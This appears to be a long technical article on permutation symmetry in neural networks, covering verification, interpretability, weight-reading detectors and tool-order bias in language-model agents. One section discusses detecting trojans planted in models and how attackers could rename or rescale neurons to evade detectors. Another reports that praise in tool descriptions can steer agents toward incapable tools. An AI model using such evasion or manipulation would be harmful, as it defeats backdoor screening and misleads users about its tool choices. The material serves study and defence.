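Such a solver repeatedly divides the problem into smaller ones and discards those that can't contain a better answer. Unless it detects the symmetry, it treats different numberings of one molecule as different solutions, so it may rule out the same bad molecule up to n! times. *Symmetry-breaking constraints* are extra conditions that exclude most of these duplicates.

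With three nodes, there are three possible edges and eight possible graphs, but only four if we ignore the numbering: those with zero, one, two and three edges. Let e₁₂ be 1 if there is an edge between nodes 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise, and define e₁₃ and e₂₃ in the same way. The constraint

e₁₂ ≥ e₁₃ ≥ e₂₃

allows exactly one numbering of each of the four graphs.

A valid constraint has to keep at least one numbering of every graph. With four nodes, putting all six edge variables in order in the same way would break this rule. Two edges can either share a node or be separate, and no renumbering turns one of these graphs into the other. Ordering the variables would leave only one graph with two edges, so the solver would never check the other kind.

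Two constraints that are valid separately can also be invalid when combined. Suppose three vehicles have speeds 2, 4 and 9, and the only edge joins the vehicles with speeds 4 and 9. If we require the speeds to be in increasing order, the edge is between nodes 2 and 3, so e₂₃ = 1 and e₁₂ = 0, which violates the edge constraint. With both constraints, the solver excludes all six numberings of the scene. If this were the only scene in which the network missed a collision, the solver would wrongly report that the network missed no collisions.

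These constraints usually help very little with local robustness queries. Such a query already specifies a graph and the features of each node, so only a reordering that leaves the whole query unchanged can produce duplicates. The constraints are most useful when the solver can choose the graph.

### Reusing proofs between vehicles

Verification tools have also used symmetries other than reordering to avoid repeating calculations. *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CacheReach, which checks that vehicles following a series of waypoints never enter an unsafe area. For each vehicle, it calculates a region containing every state the vehicle could reach over a period of time.

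Calculating these regions is slow, but many of them are the same apart from their position and direction. Suppose three identical drones each fly 100 metres, one north, one east and one west. CacheReach shifts and rotates the routes so that they all end at the same point and run in the same direction. It calculates the region for the first drone, stores it, and shifts and rotates it for the other two. The stored region is valid for another drone only if it was calculated from a set of starting states that includes every state that drone could start in. In experiments with several vehicles, including a model of a fixed-wing aircraft, this reduced the computation time by up to 66%.

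*SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) takes the idea further. It verifies one vehicle following a plan with up to hundreds of waypoints, and combines similar parts of the route before starting the proof. If 50 segments have the same length, it replaces them with one segment and places the obstacles from all 50 around it. If the vehicle avoids all these obstacles, the original plan is safe.

The combined segment may appear unsafe even when every real segment is safe, because a path that is possible on one segment may hit an obstacle from another. SceneChecker then splits the group and tries again. It was more than 30 times faster than CacheReach in one comparison, and up to 20 times faster than two other leading tools. With a neural network controlling a quadrotor, combining the segments made SceneChecker 13 times faster.

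These speedups are larger than any that the graph verifiers above get from permutation symmetry, but they come from shifting and rotating a route, not from reordering the vehicles. Identical vehicles can share CacheReach's stored results, but CacheReach treats them as independent. If the drones steer to avoid one another, the region that one can reach depends on the others, so its stored region may no longer be valid.

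The proofs also depend on the symmetry actually holding. In SceneChecker, the user specifies how to shift and rotate the vehicle's states, and the tool doesn't check that the vehicle behaves the same way after the change. A steady wind from the west would make flying east different from flying north, so a proof that reused the results for one direction in the other could be wrong.

### Graphs of unlimited size

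When a network accepts any number of entities, we can ask whether a property holds for graphs of every size, a question that doesn't arise for ordinary networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that this question is *undecidable* for some properties, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it correctly.

They consider two kinds of property. *Output reachability* holds if some permitted input produces a specified output, such as a risk of exactly zero. *Adversarial robustness*, as they define it, holds if every permitted input produces an acceptable output, such as the correct class. An algorithm for checking one would also work for checking the other, because every output is acceptable exactly when no unacceptable output is reachable.

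Both are undecidable for networks that classify whole graphs, if the graphs can be any size, the nodes can have enough neighbors and their features can carry enough information. The networks in the proof use ReLUs and sum the messages from neighbors, so they are permutation invariant.

The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle in which each tile has one word on the top and another on the bottom. The aim is to place tiles in a row, using each as often as we like, so that the top and bottom spell the same thing. For example, with the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 spells aabbaaabb on both. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, because there is no limit on how long the shortest solution might be.

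Sälzer and Lange represent each row of tiles as a graph, with a node for each letter and edges that keep the letters in order. For any set of tiles, they construct a network that outputs zero only if the graph contains a correct solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether the network can output zero would therefore solve the puzzle for every set of tiles, which no algorithm can do. The construction needs edges, so the theorem doesn't apply to Deep Sets models, whose inputs have none.

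| Network | Permitted graphs | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies whole graphs | any size, with enough neighbors and detailed enough features | no |
| Classifies whole graphs | up to a fixed number of nodes | yes |
| Classifies one node | any size, but a fixed maximum number of neighbors per node | yes |
| Classifies one node | any size, and the query can require a node connected to all the others | no, for output reachability |

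The second row holds because a limited number of nodes can be connected in only finitely many ways. With each set of connections, the graph network becomes an ordinary ReLU network, and verifying such a network is decidable if the conditions on the features and outputs are linear inequalities.

The third row covers both output reachability and robustness, again with linear conditions. The result holds even for graphs of unlimited size because a network with k layers can use information from at most k edges away. If each node has a limited number of neighbors, there are only finitely many arrangements within that distance, and an algorithm can check them all. In the last row, the node connected to all the others gives the network access to the whole graph, so the puzzle construction works again. Sälzer and Lange leave the question open for some kinds of query between these cases.

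A decidable question can still take far too long to answer. With three layers and up to ten neighbors per node, the largest arrangement in Sälzer and Lange's algorithm has 1 + 10 + 90 + 810 = 911 nodes, and the algorithm may have to check every smaller arrangement as well. GNNV avoids this search by verifying one fixed grid at a time, so its proofs don't apply if a line is added to the grid.

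## Does built-in symmetry make a model easier to interpret?

Built-in symmetry reduces the number of functions a researcher has to understand. A Deep Sets model encodes every vehicle with the same network φ, so whatever the researcher learns about φ applies to every vehicle in every row. But both φ and ρ, the network that processes the pooled result, can still be hard to understand.

### What each entity contributes

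With sum pooling, each vehicle adds its own φ(x) to the total that ρ receives, and removing the vehicle subtracts that amount. For example, if φ(x) = max(0, x − 3), a bus, van and motorcycle with speeds of 4, 9 and 2 contribute 1, 6 and 0, for a total of 7. If speed is the only input to φ, a researcher can plot φ as a single curve that shows how the model encodes every vehicle in every scene.

These are contributions to the total, but ρ may not preserve their proportions in the output. Suppose ρ subtracts 6 from the total and replaces negative results with zero, so the output is 1. Removing the bus lowers the total to 6 and the output to 0. Removing the van instead also lowers the output to 0. Each vehicle therefore seems responsible for the whole output, and there is no obvious way to divide the output between them.

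The contributions also depend on how the model divides the computation between φ and ρ. In a model that always receives three vehicles, we could add 10 to φ's output for each vehicle and make ρ subtract 30 from the total. The model's outputs would be the same, but the contributions would become 11, 16 and 10, and the motorcycle would no longer appear irrelevant. The differences between vehicles are more meaningful here, since the van still contributes 5 more than the bus.

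### When a few entities determine the output

Max pooling discards more information than a sum, which can make the output easier to trace to specific inputs. PointNet is a network that classifies objects from point clouds, which are unordered sets of points on an object's surface. A shared network h computes K features for each point, max pooling keeps the largest value of each feature, and a final network γ turns these K maxima into an answer. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) proved in *PointNet* that at most K points, which they call the *critical set*, determine the answer, however large the cloud is.

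Here is an example with five points and two features.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 4 |
| Maximum | 8 | 7 |

The critical set is A and B. Deleting C, D and E leaves the maxima at 8 and 7, so the input to γ stays the same. Adding a point with features (7, 7) also leaves that input unchanged, but adding one with features (9, 1) raises the first maximum to 9.

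To prove this in general, for each feature we choose one point in the original cloud that attains its maximum. These form a set C of at most K points, because one point may attain several maxima. Let N be the set of all possible points at which no feature exceeds its original maximum. Suppose a cloud T includes C and lies within N. Each feature's maximum over T is at least the original because T includes C, and at most the original because T lies within N. The maxima are therefore the same, so the answer is too.

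If a collision model pooled two features in this way, an engineer could reproduce a false alarm from a fifty-vehicle scene with at most two of the vehicles. But the bound only helps when K, the number of pooled features, is smaller than the number of entities. In their main classification experiments, Qi and colleagues used 1,024 features and 1,024 points per object, so every point could be critical under the theorem. The evidence that fewer points matter comes from their visualisations, in which the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton.

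Deleting a critical point may also leave the answer unchanged. If γ ignores feature 2, deleting A from the table changes one of the maxima but not the answer. And if a sixth point tied with B at 8 for feature 1, either point could be in the critical set, and deleting B alone would change nothing.

The theorem covers the basic network, which classified 87.1% of test objects correctly. The most accurate version, at 89.2%, also has two small networks that use the whole cloud to align the points and their features. Deleting a point that isn't critical in the main network can still change the alignment, and therefore the answer. The alignment networks also use max pooling, so each has its own critical set. To be sure the answer stays the same, we have to keep every point that is in any of the three sets.

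In these experiments, the basic network was more accurate with max pooling (87.1%) than with mean pooling (83.8%) or a weighted sum (83.0%). When half the points were missing, its accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers chose the remaining points. The theorem can't fully explain why the drop was so small, since deleting half the points at random usually deletes some critical ones. Nearby points with similar features can often take their place.

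### Replacing the shared function with a formula

A shared function with few inputs is also a good target for *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Suppose a network predicts the motion of ten planets by applying one learned function to each pair and adding up the results. If each planet has a mass and three coordinates, the whole system has 40 inputs, but the pairwise function has only eight. If the function's output is 8, 2 and 0.5 at distances of 1, 2 and 4, with the masses fixed, the search might return 8/r², where r is the distance. That formula would apply to any number of planets.

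Cranmer and colleagues used this approach in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). They trained graph networks with a penalty that encouraged simple messages between nodes, then fitted formulas to the networks' internal functions. They recovered known force laws and found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter that was more accurate than the network on unfamiliar data.

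The search can fail to find a natural formula even when the network's predictions are perfect. If the true force has three components, φ could output three mixtures of them, and ρ could undo the mixing after the sum. A formula fitted to one output of φ would then describe a mixture rather than the force along one axis. Encouraging the network to use as few message components as possible makes the fitting easier but doesn't prevent the mixing.

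Another approach is to make the functions readable from the start. *Interpretable Set Functions* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) constrains parts of the model so that the output never falls when a chosen input rises. In a collision model, for example, such a constraint could guarantee that a higher speed never lowers the predicted risk. Cotter and colleagues reported accuracy similar to that of Deep Sets on real data.

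### Where the symmetry doesn't help

Zaheer and colleagues use a base-4 code to show that every function of a set can be written in the Deep Sets form when the possible entities can be numbered. This includes functions that nobody could summarise, so we can't tell whether people can understand a model just from knowing that it has this form.

Self-attention creates another difficulty, because it combines the entities before pooling. Suppose two successive layers both use these attention weights:

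| | Bus | Van | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Van | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Motorcycle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the second layer, the bus gives the motorcycle's row a weight of 0.2. But all three rows already contain information about the motorcycle from the first layer. If we ignore the other operations in each layer, the motorcycle's total share of the bus's representation is

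0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

A researcher who read only the second layer's weights would therefore underestimate the motorcycle's influence. Adding a fourth vehicle would also change the weights, because each row has to add up to one. The layer is still exactly equivariant, but a researcher can't study how it processes one vehicle without considering the others.

### Do the hidden layers have to be symmetric?

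If every layer of a network is equivariant, so is the whole network. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) shows that a network can be equivariant even when some of its layers are not. Symmetric layers would be easier to describe, but a researcher who finds that an ordinary network has learned a symmetry can't assume that each layer has it too.

Bökman and Kahl's simplest example of a symmetric network with a layer that isn't equivariant has two inputs and one hidden neuron, which computes max(0, x₁). The network multiplies the result by zero, so its output is always zero and swapping the inputs never changes it. But the hidden neuron responds only to the first input, so the first layer isn't equivariant. One could easily make it equivariant, without changing the output, by replacing the neuron with one that ignores both inputs. Bökman and Kahl prove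 that any symmetric two-layer network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output can be replaced by a network of the same size that has equivariant layers and computes the same function. They leave the general question open.

In another example, the asymmetric network is more accurate. The task is to compute |x|, which is the same for x and −x, with one hidden neuron and no constant terms. With symmetric layers, the network returns zero for every input. An asymmetric network can compute max(0, x), which is correct for positive inputs and zero for negative ones, so its average error is half that of the symmetric network if x and −x are equally common. With two hidden neurons, a symmetric network can compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|.

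The data can also hide the asymmetry. Suppose every image in a dataset contains a shape and its mirror image. A network that detects the shape in only one orientation will give the same answer when a tester flips any of these images, but it would fail on a new image that contained only the other orientation. A researcher would therefore be wrong to infer from the flip tests that the network has a detector for each orientation.

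For some networks, however, the symmetry of the whole network determines the structure of its layers. Bökman and Kahl prove this for two-layer networks whose weight matrices are both square and invertible. In such a network, transforming the input must rearrange the hidden neurons' values, possibly multiplying them by positive numbers. It can't blend the values of different neurons, because adding values before a ReLU can give a different result from adding them after it. For 1 and −1, adding before the ReLU gives 0, while adding after it gives 1.

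In a network that has learned to ignore the order of three vehicles, a researcher could look for groups of neurons that have the same weights in different orders. If the first layer is equivariant, a neuron that gives the vehicles' speeds weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 needs five other neurons with the same weights in the other orders. For ten vehicles, a neuron with ten different weights would need 3,628,799 others. A layer of ordinary size can therefore be equivariant only if its neurons give many of the vehicles the same weight.

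Bökman and Kahl tested trained networks for a simpler symmetry, horizontal flipping of images. If the layers have this symmetry, each image filter is either its own mirror image or the mirror image of another filter. They flipped every filter in a copy of the network, renumbered the copy's neurons to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If the layers are symmetric, the copy should match the original and the averaged network should be just as accurate. They call the relative loss of accuracy the *barrier*. For example, if the original and the copy each score 90% and the averaged network scores 86.4%, the barrier is 4%.

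They trained about twenty networks of each type on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training or design | Accuracy | Relative change in output after flipping | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped images | 87.9% | 0.410 | 5.0% |
| Flipped images added | 90.1% | 0.282 | 4.0% |
| Flipped images, plus a penalty for changes in output | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.2% |
| Built-in symmetry | 89.9% | 0.000001 | 0.1% |

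The penalty produced layers almost as symmetric as the built-in ones. The barrier for the built-in layers should be exactly zero but wasn't, probably because the matching method makes mistakes. Adding flipped images had a much smaller effect, giving a barrier of 4.0%, which is not far below the 5.1% from averaging two separately trained networks.

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the barrier for networks trained with labels was 3.8% or 5.4%, depending on the training method, and the penalty reduced it to 0.5%. Four networks trained without labels had barriers of 8% to 17%, yet three of them changed their outputs less when images were flipped than either network trained with labels and no penalty. So a network with a more invariant output doesn't always have more symmetric layers.

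The image width also mattered, because some layers sample every second pixel from the left edge and can't treat left and right identically when the width is even. Enlarging the images from 224 to 225 pixels, together with the penalty, reduced the barrier to less than 0.01%.

### Explanations should respect the symmetry too

Instead of inspecting the layers, a researcher can explain each prediction, for example by scoring how much each input mattered. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, argue that a faithful explanation of an invariant model must be consistent with that invariance. Importance scores should be equivariant, so that each vehicle keeps its score when the list is reordered. Lists of the most influential training examples and of the concepts present in the input should be invariant.

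An explanation can depend on the order of the inputs even when the model is symmetric. Many methods score an input by comparing it with a baseline. Suppose a model adds up three speeds, and a method scores each one by subtracting the baseline value for its row. With a baseline of (0, 5, 10), the scores for a bus, van and motorcycle at speeds (4, 9, 2) are 4, 4 and −8. If we list the motorcycle first, the input is (2, 4, 9) and the scores are 2, −1 and −1. The motorcycle's score changes from −8 to 2, although the model's output is 15 both times. A baseline of 5 in every row gives the motorcycle a score of −3 in either order.

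To measure such failures, Crabbé and van der Schaar average a similarity score over the permitted transformations. If e(x) is the list of importance scores for input x, their *equivariance score* is

the average over all P of similarity(e(Px), P e(x)).

For numerical explanations, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For example, suppose the scores for the bus, van and motorcycle are (1, 5, 0). If we move the motorcycle to the front, the scores should become (0, 1, 5). If the method returns (1, 5, 0) again, the similarity is 5/26, or about 0.19. For invariant explanations, the similarity is computed directly between e(Px) and e(x).

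Some of the experiments involved more than 10³² permutations, so the researchers averaged over a random sample. In one example with images of clothing, a model gave exactly the same probability of a T-shirt before and after a transformation, but the popular method Gradient SHAP produced clearly different importance maps.

They also show that combining explanations over several transformations makes any method more invariant. This also works for importance scores if we return each vehicle's score to its original place before averaging. In the baseline example, we compare each vehicle with 0, 5 and 10 equally often across the six orders, so the average scores are −1, 4 and −3, the same as with a baseline of 5. Averaging over every order takes n! runs, as it does for a model's outputs.

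However, an explanation can get a perfect score and still be wrong. A method that gives every vehicle an importance of 1 is exactly equivariant for every model, but its explanations are useless. The test also assumes that the model is invariant. If the model depends on the order of the list, a faithful explanation should change with the order.

### Networks that inspect other networks

Symmetry can also help with automated inspection, in which one network takes another network's weights as its input. Here the interchangeable entities are the inspected network's hidden neurons. Renumbering them doesn't change the function that network computes, so it shouldn't change the inspecting network's output.

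Zhou, Yang and colleagues built inspectors with this symmetry in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*. Renumbering a layer's neurons reorders the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next in the same way. Their equivariant layer therefore updates each weight using that weight, the sums of the rows and columns that involve the same neurons, and the total of each matrix. This layer extends the two-weight layer for lists, which uses each entity and the sum of all entities.

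In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used the inspector to predict the accuracy of small image classifiers from their weights. They measured how well the predicted ranking matched the true one, on a scale from −1 to 1. On two sets of classifiers, the inspector scored 0.934 and 0.931, while a method that used summary statistics of the weights scored 0.915 and 0.843. A version of the inspector that also treated the input and output neurons as interchangeable scored 0.922 and 0.856. Those neurons have fixed meanings, so this version assumes a symmetry that doesn't exist, although the researchers gave it position information to compensate.

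In another experiment, each input was a small network that stored one image in its weights, and the inspector had to identify the image. On handwritten digits, the best symmetric inspector was correct 92.9% of the time. An ordinary network was correct 14.5% of the time, or 21.0% when the researchers also trained it on copies of the input networks with their neurons renumbered.

One practical use is detecting *trojans*, hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and that a particular trigger activates. An attacker can renumber the neurons freely, and so could easily evade a detector that depends on their order. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of detecting trojans. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several detectors that ignore neuron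 order.

Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. One team's permutation-invariant networks scored between 0.67 and 0.98 when they used the weights alone, and often weren't among the leaders. On models that detect malware in PDF files, a version that read the raw weights scored 0.80 and one that read histograms scored 0.67. Another team scored 0.99 in the programme's first malware round with a conventional classifier that used statistics such as the mean and maximum of the weights, though the teams may not have used the same test models.

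Statistics like the mean and maximum don't depend on the order of the weights either, so this isn't evidence against permutation invariance. It suggests that the choice of invariant features mattered more than learning them with a specialised network. Reese and colleagues suggest that the team's networks may have performed worse because they also ignored the order of the layers, which does affect what a model computes. The raw-weight version also ran out of memory on ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights.

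A third approach in the programme sorted all the numbers in each block of weights, then applied a simple linear classifier.

| Models inspected | Unsorted weights | Sorted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, trained from random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, trained from random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
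| Street scenes, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting neurons helped with models trained from random weights, whose neurons have no consistent order. The programme's own models, including the street-scene ones, typically started from a pretrained network. Models with the same starting point are likely to have their neurons in roughly the same order, so sorting the neurons removes useful information for little benefit.

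Sorting also removes information about which weights belong to the same neuron, not just how the neurons are numbered. For example, a layer with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a layer with rows (1, 4) and (3, 2) both give 1, 2, 3, 4. But renumbering the neurons can't turn one layer into the other, because only the first has a neuron with weights 1 and 2.

Besides renumbering neurons, an attacker can change a ReLU network's weights without changing its function by doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. For example, 3 × max(0, x) equals 1.5 × max(0, 2x). The maximum weight changes from 3 to 2, so a detector that ignores the order of the neurons could still classify the two versions differently.

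Detecting a trojan doesn't explain how it works, either. Reese and colleagues note that weight analysis gives only the probability that a model contains a trojan, not its trigger, and works less well on large, complex models. They suggest using it to screen models quickly, then checking suspicious ones with *trigger inversion*, a slower method that searches for an input that activates the trojan.

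## Why do language-model agents depend on the order of their tools?

A *language-model agent* is a language model that can use other software, called *tools*, to do things like look up a forecast or send an email. Its prompt describes each available tool, and the model calls a tool by writing its name. The order of the descriptions can change which tool the model calls. Self-attention on its own is equivariant, so this dependence on order comes from the position encoding and causal mask that language models add to it.

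### Two tool descriptions in a transformer

Suppose a prompt describes tool A, then tool B, and ends with the user's request. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If each description is 50 tokens long, A occupies positions 1 to 50, B occupies positions 51 to 100, and the request starts at position 101. Swapping the descriptions moves A to positions 51 to 100. Some models encode position by adding a different vector at each position, and others by adjusting the attention score between two tokens according to the distance between them. In either case, moving A closer to the request can change the attention weights from the request's tokens to A's.

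The causal mask creates a second difference by letting B's tokens use A's tokens but not the reverse. If A can email 3 people at once and B can email 500, B's representation can include the fact that its limit is higher, while A's can't include any comparison with B. The request's tokens can use both descriptions because they come after both.

In the notation of the earlier proof, the mask adds a table M to the scores S before the softmax. An entry of M is 0 where one token may attend to another and −∞ where it may not, which gives that pair a weight of zero. Reordering the tokens by P turns S into PSPᵀ. For the layer to be equivariant, M would have to become PMPᵀ, but M depends only on positions, so it stays the same and the layer is not equivariant.

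Removing the position encoding therefore doesn't restore the symmetry. For example, suppose A, B and the request are single tokens with values 6, 2 and 1. There is no position encoding, and each layer replaces a token's value with the average of all the values that token can use.

| | A listed first | B listed first |
|---|---|---|
| A after layer 1 | 6 | 4 |
| B after layer 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Request after layer 1 | 3 | 3 |
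| Request after layer 2 | 4.33 | 3 |

After one layer, the request has the same value in both orders because it averages the same three numbers. The second layer averages the first layer's outputs, which depend on which tool came first. The second tool's representation includes part of the first tool's value, so the first tool's value reaches the request by more routes. In this example, the request's final value includes 11/18 of the first tool's value and only 5/18 of the second's. Trained models don't spread their attention evenly, so we can't use this calculation to predict which position a real model will favor.

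Removing both the position information and the mask would make the model's output independent of word order as well as tool order. The model would process "converts dollars to euros" and "converts euros to dollars" identically, and the information about which words belong to which tool would be lost. Making only the tools interchangeable requires changing the positions and the mask while preserving the word order within each description.

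A model with a mask and a position encoding doesn't have to depend on tool order. Training could produce weights for which the order makes almost no difference, so we need experiments to find out whether a given model depends on the order.

### Identical tools, unequal use

The simplest experiment offers a model two tools that differ only in name. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took questions from a benchmark that supplies the one tool needed for each question, and added a copy of that tool. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly on 80.2% of the questions and the second on 13.6%. It could call both, and it used at least one correctly on 81.0%, so the second copy was the only one it used correctly on just 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first copy correctly on 76.7% of the questions and the second on none.

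The copies had names ending in 1 and 2, so if the one ending in 1 always came first, the number itself might explain some of the gap. When Faghih and colleagues later tested the effect of editing a description, they ran every question with the tools in both orders, so each description had the better position equally often.

In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable APIs, the interfaces through which software uses a service, from real online services. For example, any of the five APIs in the weather group can answer the same forecast question. They wrote 100 queries for each group and ran each query five times, rotating the list by one place each time so that every API came first once.

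They measured how far a model's choices were from an even split. If Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to the i-th position in the list, the *positional bias* is

½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|.

For example, suppose a model picks the first position 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The bias is ½(0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to make the split even. A model that always picked the first position would have a bias of 0.8. The same formula, applied to the share each API received over all five orders, measures the model's preference for particular providers.

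| Model | Positional bias | Provider bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.336 | 0.320 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B | 0.391 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.504 | 0.249 |

DeepSeek's model had the strongest preference for positions and the weakest for providers. Similarly, within the groups, position usually mattered little when a model strongly preferred one API and mattered more when no API stood out. Larger models were less biased than smaller ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, reduced the bias only modestly.

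Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model had to call exactly one of two tools. Wang ran every trial in both orders and swapped the tools' names in half of the variants, so a preference for one name can't explain the results. When the listings were identical, both models chose the first tool about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, a gap of 72 percentage points. Wang had fixed the analysis before collecting the data. On types of task held back until the end, the gap was 65 points for nano and 35 for mini.

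The favored position varies by model. In an earlier, exploratory experiment with two neutral descriptions, Wang found that DeepSeek-V3 and three OpenAI models picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second in 79%.

### Harmless ties and wrong choices

When two tools are identical, the user gets the same result from either. A symmetric model would give them equal probability, and a random draw could then choose between them. Always choosing the first doesn't harm the user, but the provider listed second loses most of the traffic. Tools that perform the same function may also differ in other ways, and Blankenstein and colleagues point out that a biased model could repeatedly pick a slow or unreliable service.

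Tool order does more harm when only one of the tools can complete the task. Wang measured GPT-5.4-nano's preference for the first position with several kinds of listing, but originally planned only to compare identical listings.

| The two listings | First position's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Identical | +72 |
| Equivalent, in different words | +47 |
| One tool doesn't cover the region or language needed | 0 |
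| One tool's numeric limit is too small, but its description praises it | −71 |

In the third row, nano always called the capable tool, wherever it was in the list. When asked for a forecast for Nairobi, it never called a tool that covered only the United States. Its strong preference for the first of two identical tools had no effect on these choices.

In the last row, one task was to email 120 people. One tool had a limit of 3 recipients, but its description began with several sentences of praise. The other had a limit of 500 and a plain description. Over four tasks of this kind, nano called the capable tool in about 14% of trials when it was listed first and 85% when it was listed second, so the order largely determined whether the agent could complete the task. The praise was part of the cause, since nano called the capable tool in 84% of trials without it. When the listings also gave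 the limits in separate fields, it did so in 88%, and the gap between the positions shrank from 71 points to 20.

Wording can also matter more than position. In trials with equally capable tools, nano called a praised tool 98% of the time when it came second, but called the first of two plain tools only 76% of the time. A test that uses only identical tools therefore measures how a model breaks ties, not how often order leads to a wrong choice. As with the power-grid models, a tester has to check whether each of the conflicting answers is correct.

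### Measuring flips

The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change when the same items are listed in another order. It depends on how many orders the tester tries. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) asked each question in six orders and counted a flip if the answers weren't all the same. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the content of the chosen option rather than its letter, because the letter of the right answer changes when the options move.

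A flip doesn't prove that the order mattered, since a language model can give different answers to exactly the same prompt. Suppose a model ignores order completely, but on every question it gives its usual answer with probability 0.9 and some other fixed answer with probability 0.1. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The probability that six runs don't all agree is

1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶ ≈ 47%.

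A tester who shuffled the list before each run would measure a flip rate of 47% even for a model that did not depend on the order.

To correct for this, testers can send the original, unshuffled prompt the same number of times and subtract its flip rate from the shuffled prompts' rate. The number of runs has to match, because two runs of the original prompt would give a baseline of only 18% in this example. Paruchuri and colleagues did this for two Gemini models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. Even at this setting, rounding differences on a busy server can change the output.

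| Items reordered | Model | Six different orders | Same order six times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| Medical images | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Medical text passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| Medical text passages | Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

For Gemini 3 Flash, most of the flips in these tests would probably have happened without any reordering. But on a set of general multiple-choice questions, between 51% and 75% of the flip rate remained after subtracting the rate without reordering.

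The difference is only an estimate of the effect of order. If a question's answer already changes when the same prompt is repeated, reordering can't add another change, so noise in the model's answers can hide a real order effect. This may be why the estimated effect for answer options fell from about 5 points at temperature 0 to about 2 at higher temperatures. The baseline also comes from a single order, and the model may be more or less consistent in other orders.

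### Images, sets and worked examples

Paruchuri and colleagues used the flip rate to audit 18 *multimodal* models, which accept images as well as text. They ran more than 400,000 trials in May 2026. The flip rates below are averages over all 18 models, before subtracting any baseline.

| Items reordered | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| A mixture of text and images | 50% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% |
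| Answer options | 36% |
| Ranked documents | 26% |
| Sets of images | 24% |

For sets of images, the researchers first removed questions that referred to an image by its place in the list. If a question asks about the second image, the correct answer should change when the images move. In one of the two image datasets, 52 of the 70 questions were of this kind, so including them in the flip rate would have meant counting many correct changes as failures.

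Every model flipped on some questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average flip rate over the five kinds of reordering, at 13.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 17%, ChatGPT 5.5 averaged 19%, and the smallest open model averaged 62%. More capable models tended to flip less (rank correlation −0.95), but the researchers estimated capability from the same trials, and several of the models belong to the same families.

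None of these experiments, on tools or on other inputs, includes a model released after May 2026. The trend in the audit suggests that more capable later models will flip less often, but it doesn't show how much less, and it comes mostly from tasks other than choosing a tool.

The audit included a small test of tool order, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. When the request made clear which tool was needed, reordering the descriptions changed none of the 200 answers. On a harder set of requests, 52% of Pro's answers and 55% of Flash's changed, and both models were right in about 77% of trials. If each request has only one correct answer, every change means the model was wrong in at least one order. However, the researchers didn't measure how often answers change when the same tool prompt is repeated, so some of these changes may be noise.

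Ties can't explain why a model's answer flips in a task with one clear answer. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models whether a given word or number belonged to a set of three or four items. They tried every order of each set with thousands of phrasings of the question, more than 60 million prompts in total. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that "East" isn't in the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades), but got it wrong when the set was written (Hearts, Spades, Clubs).

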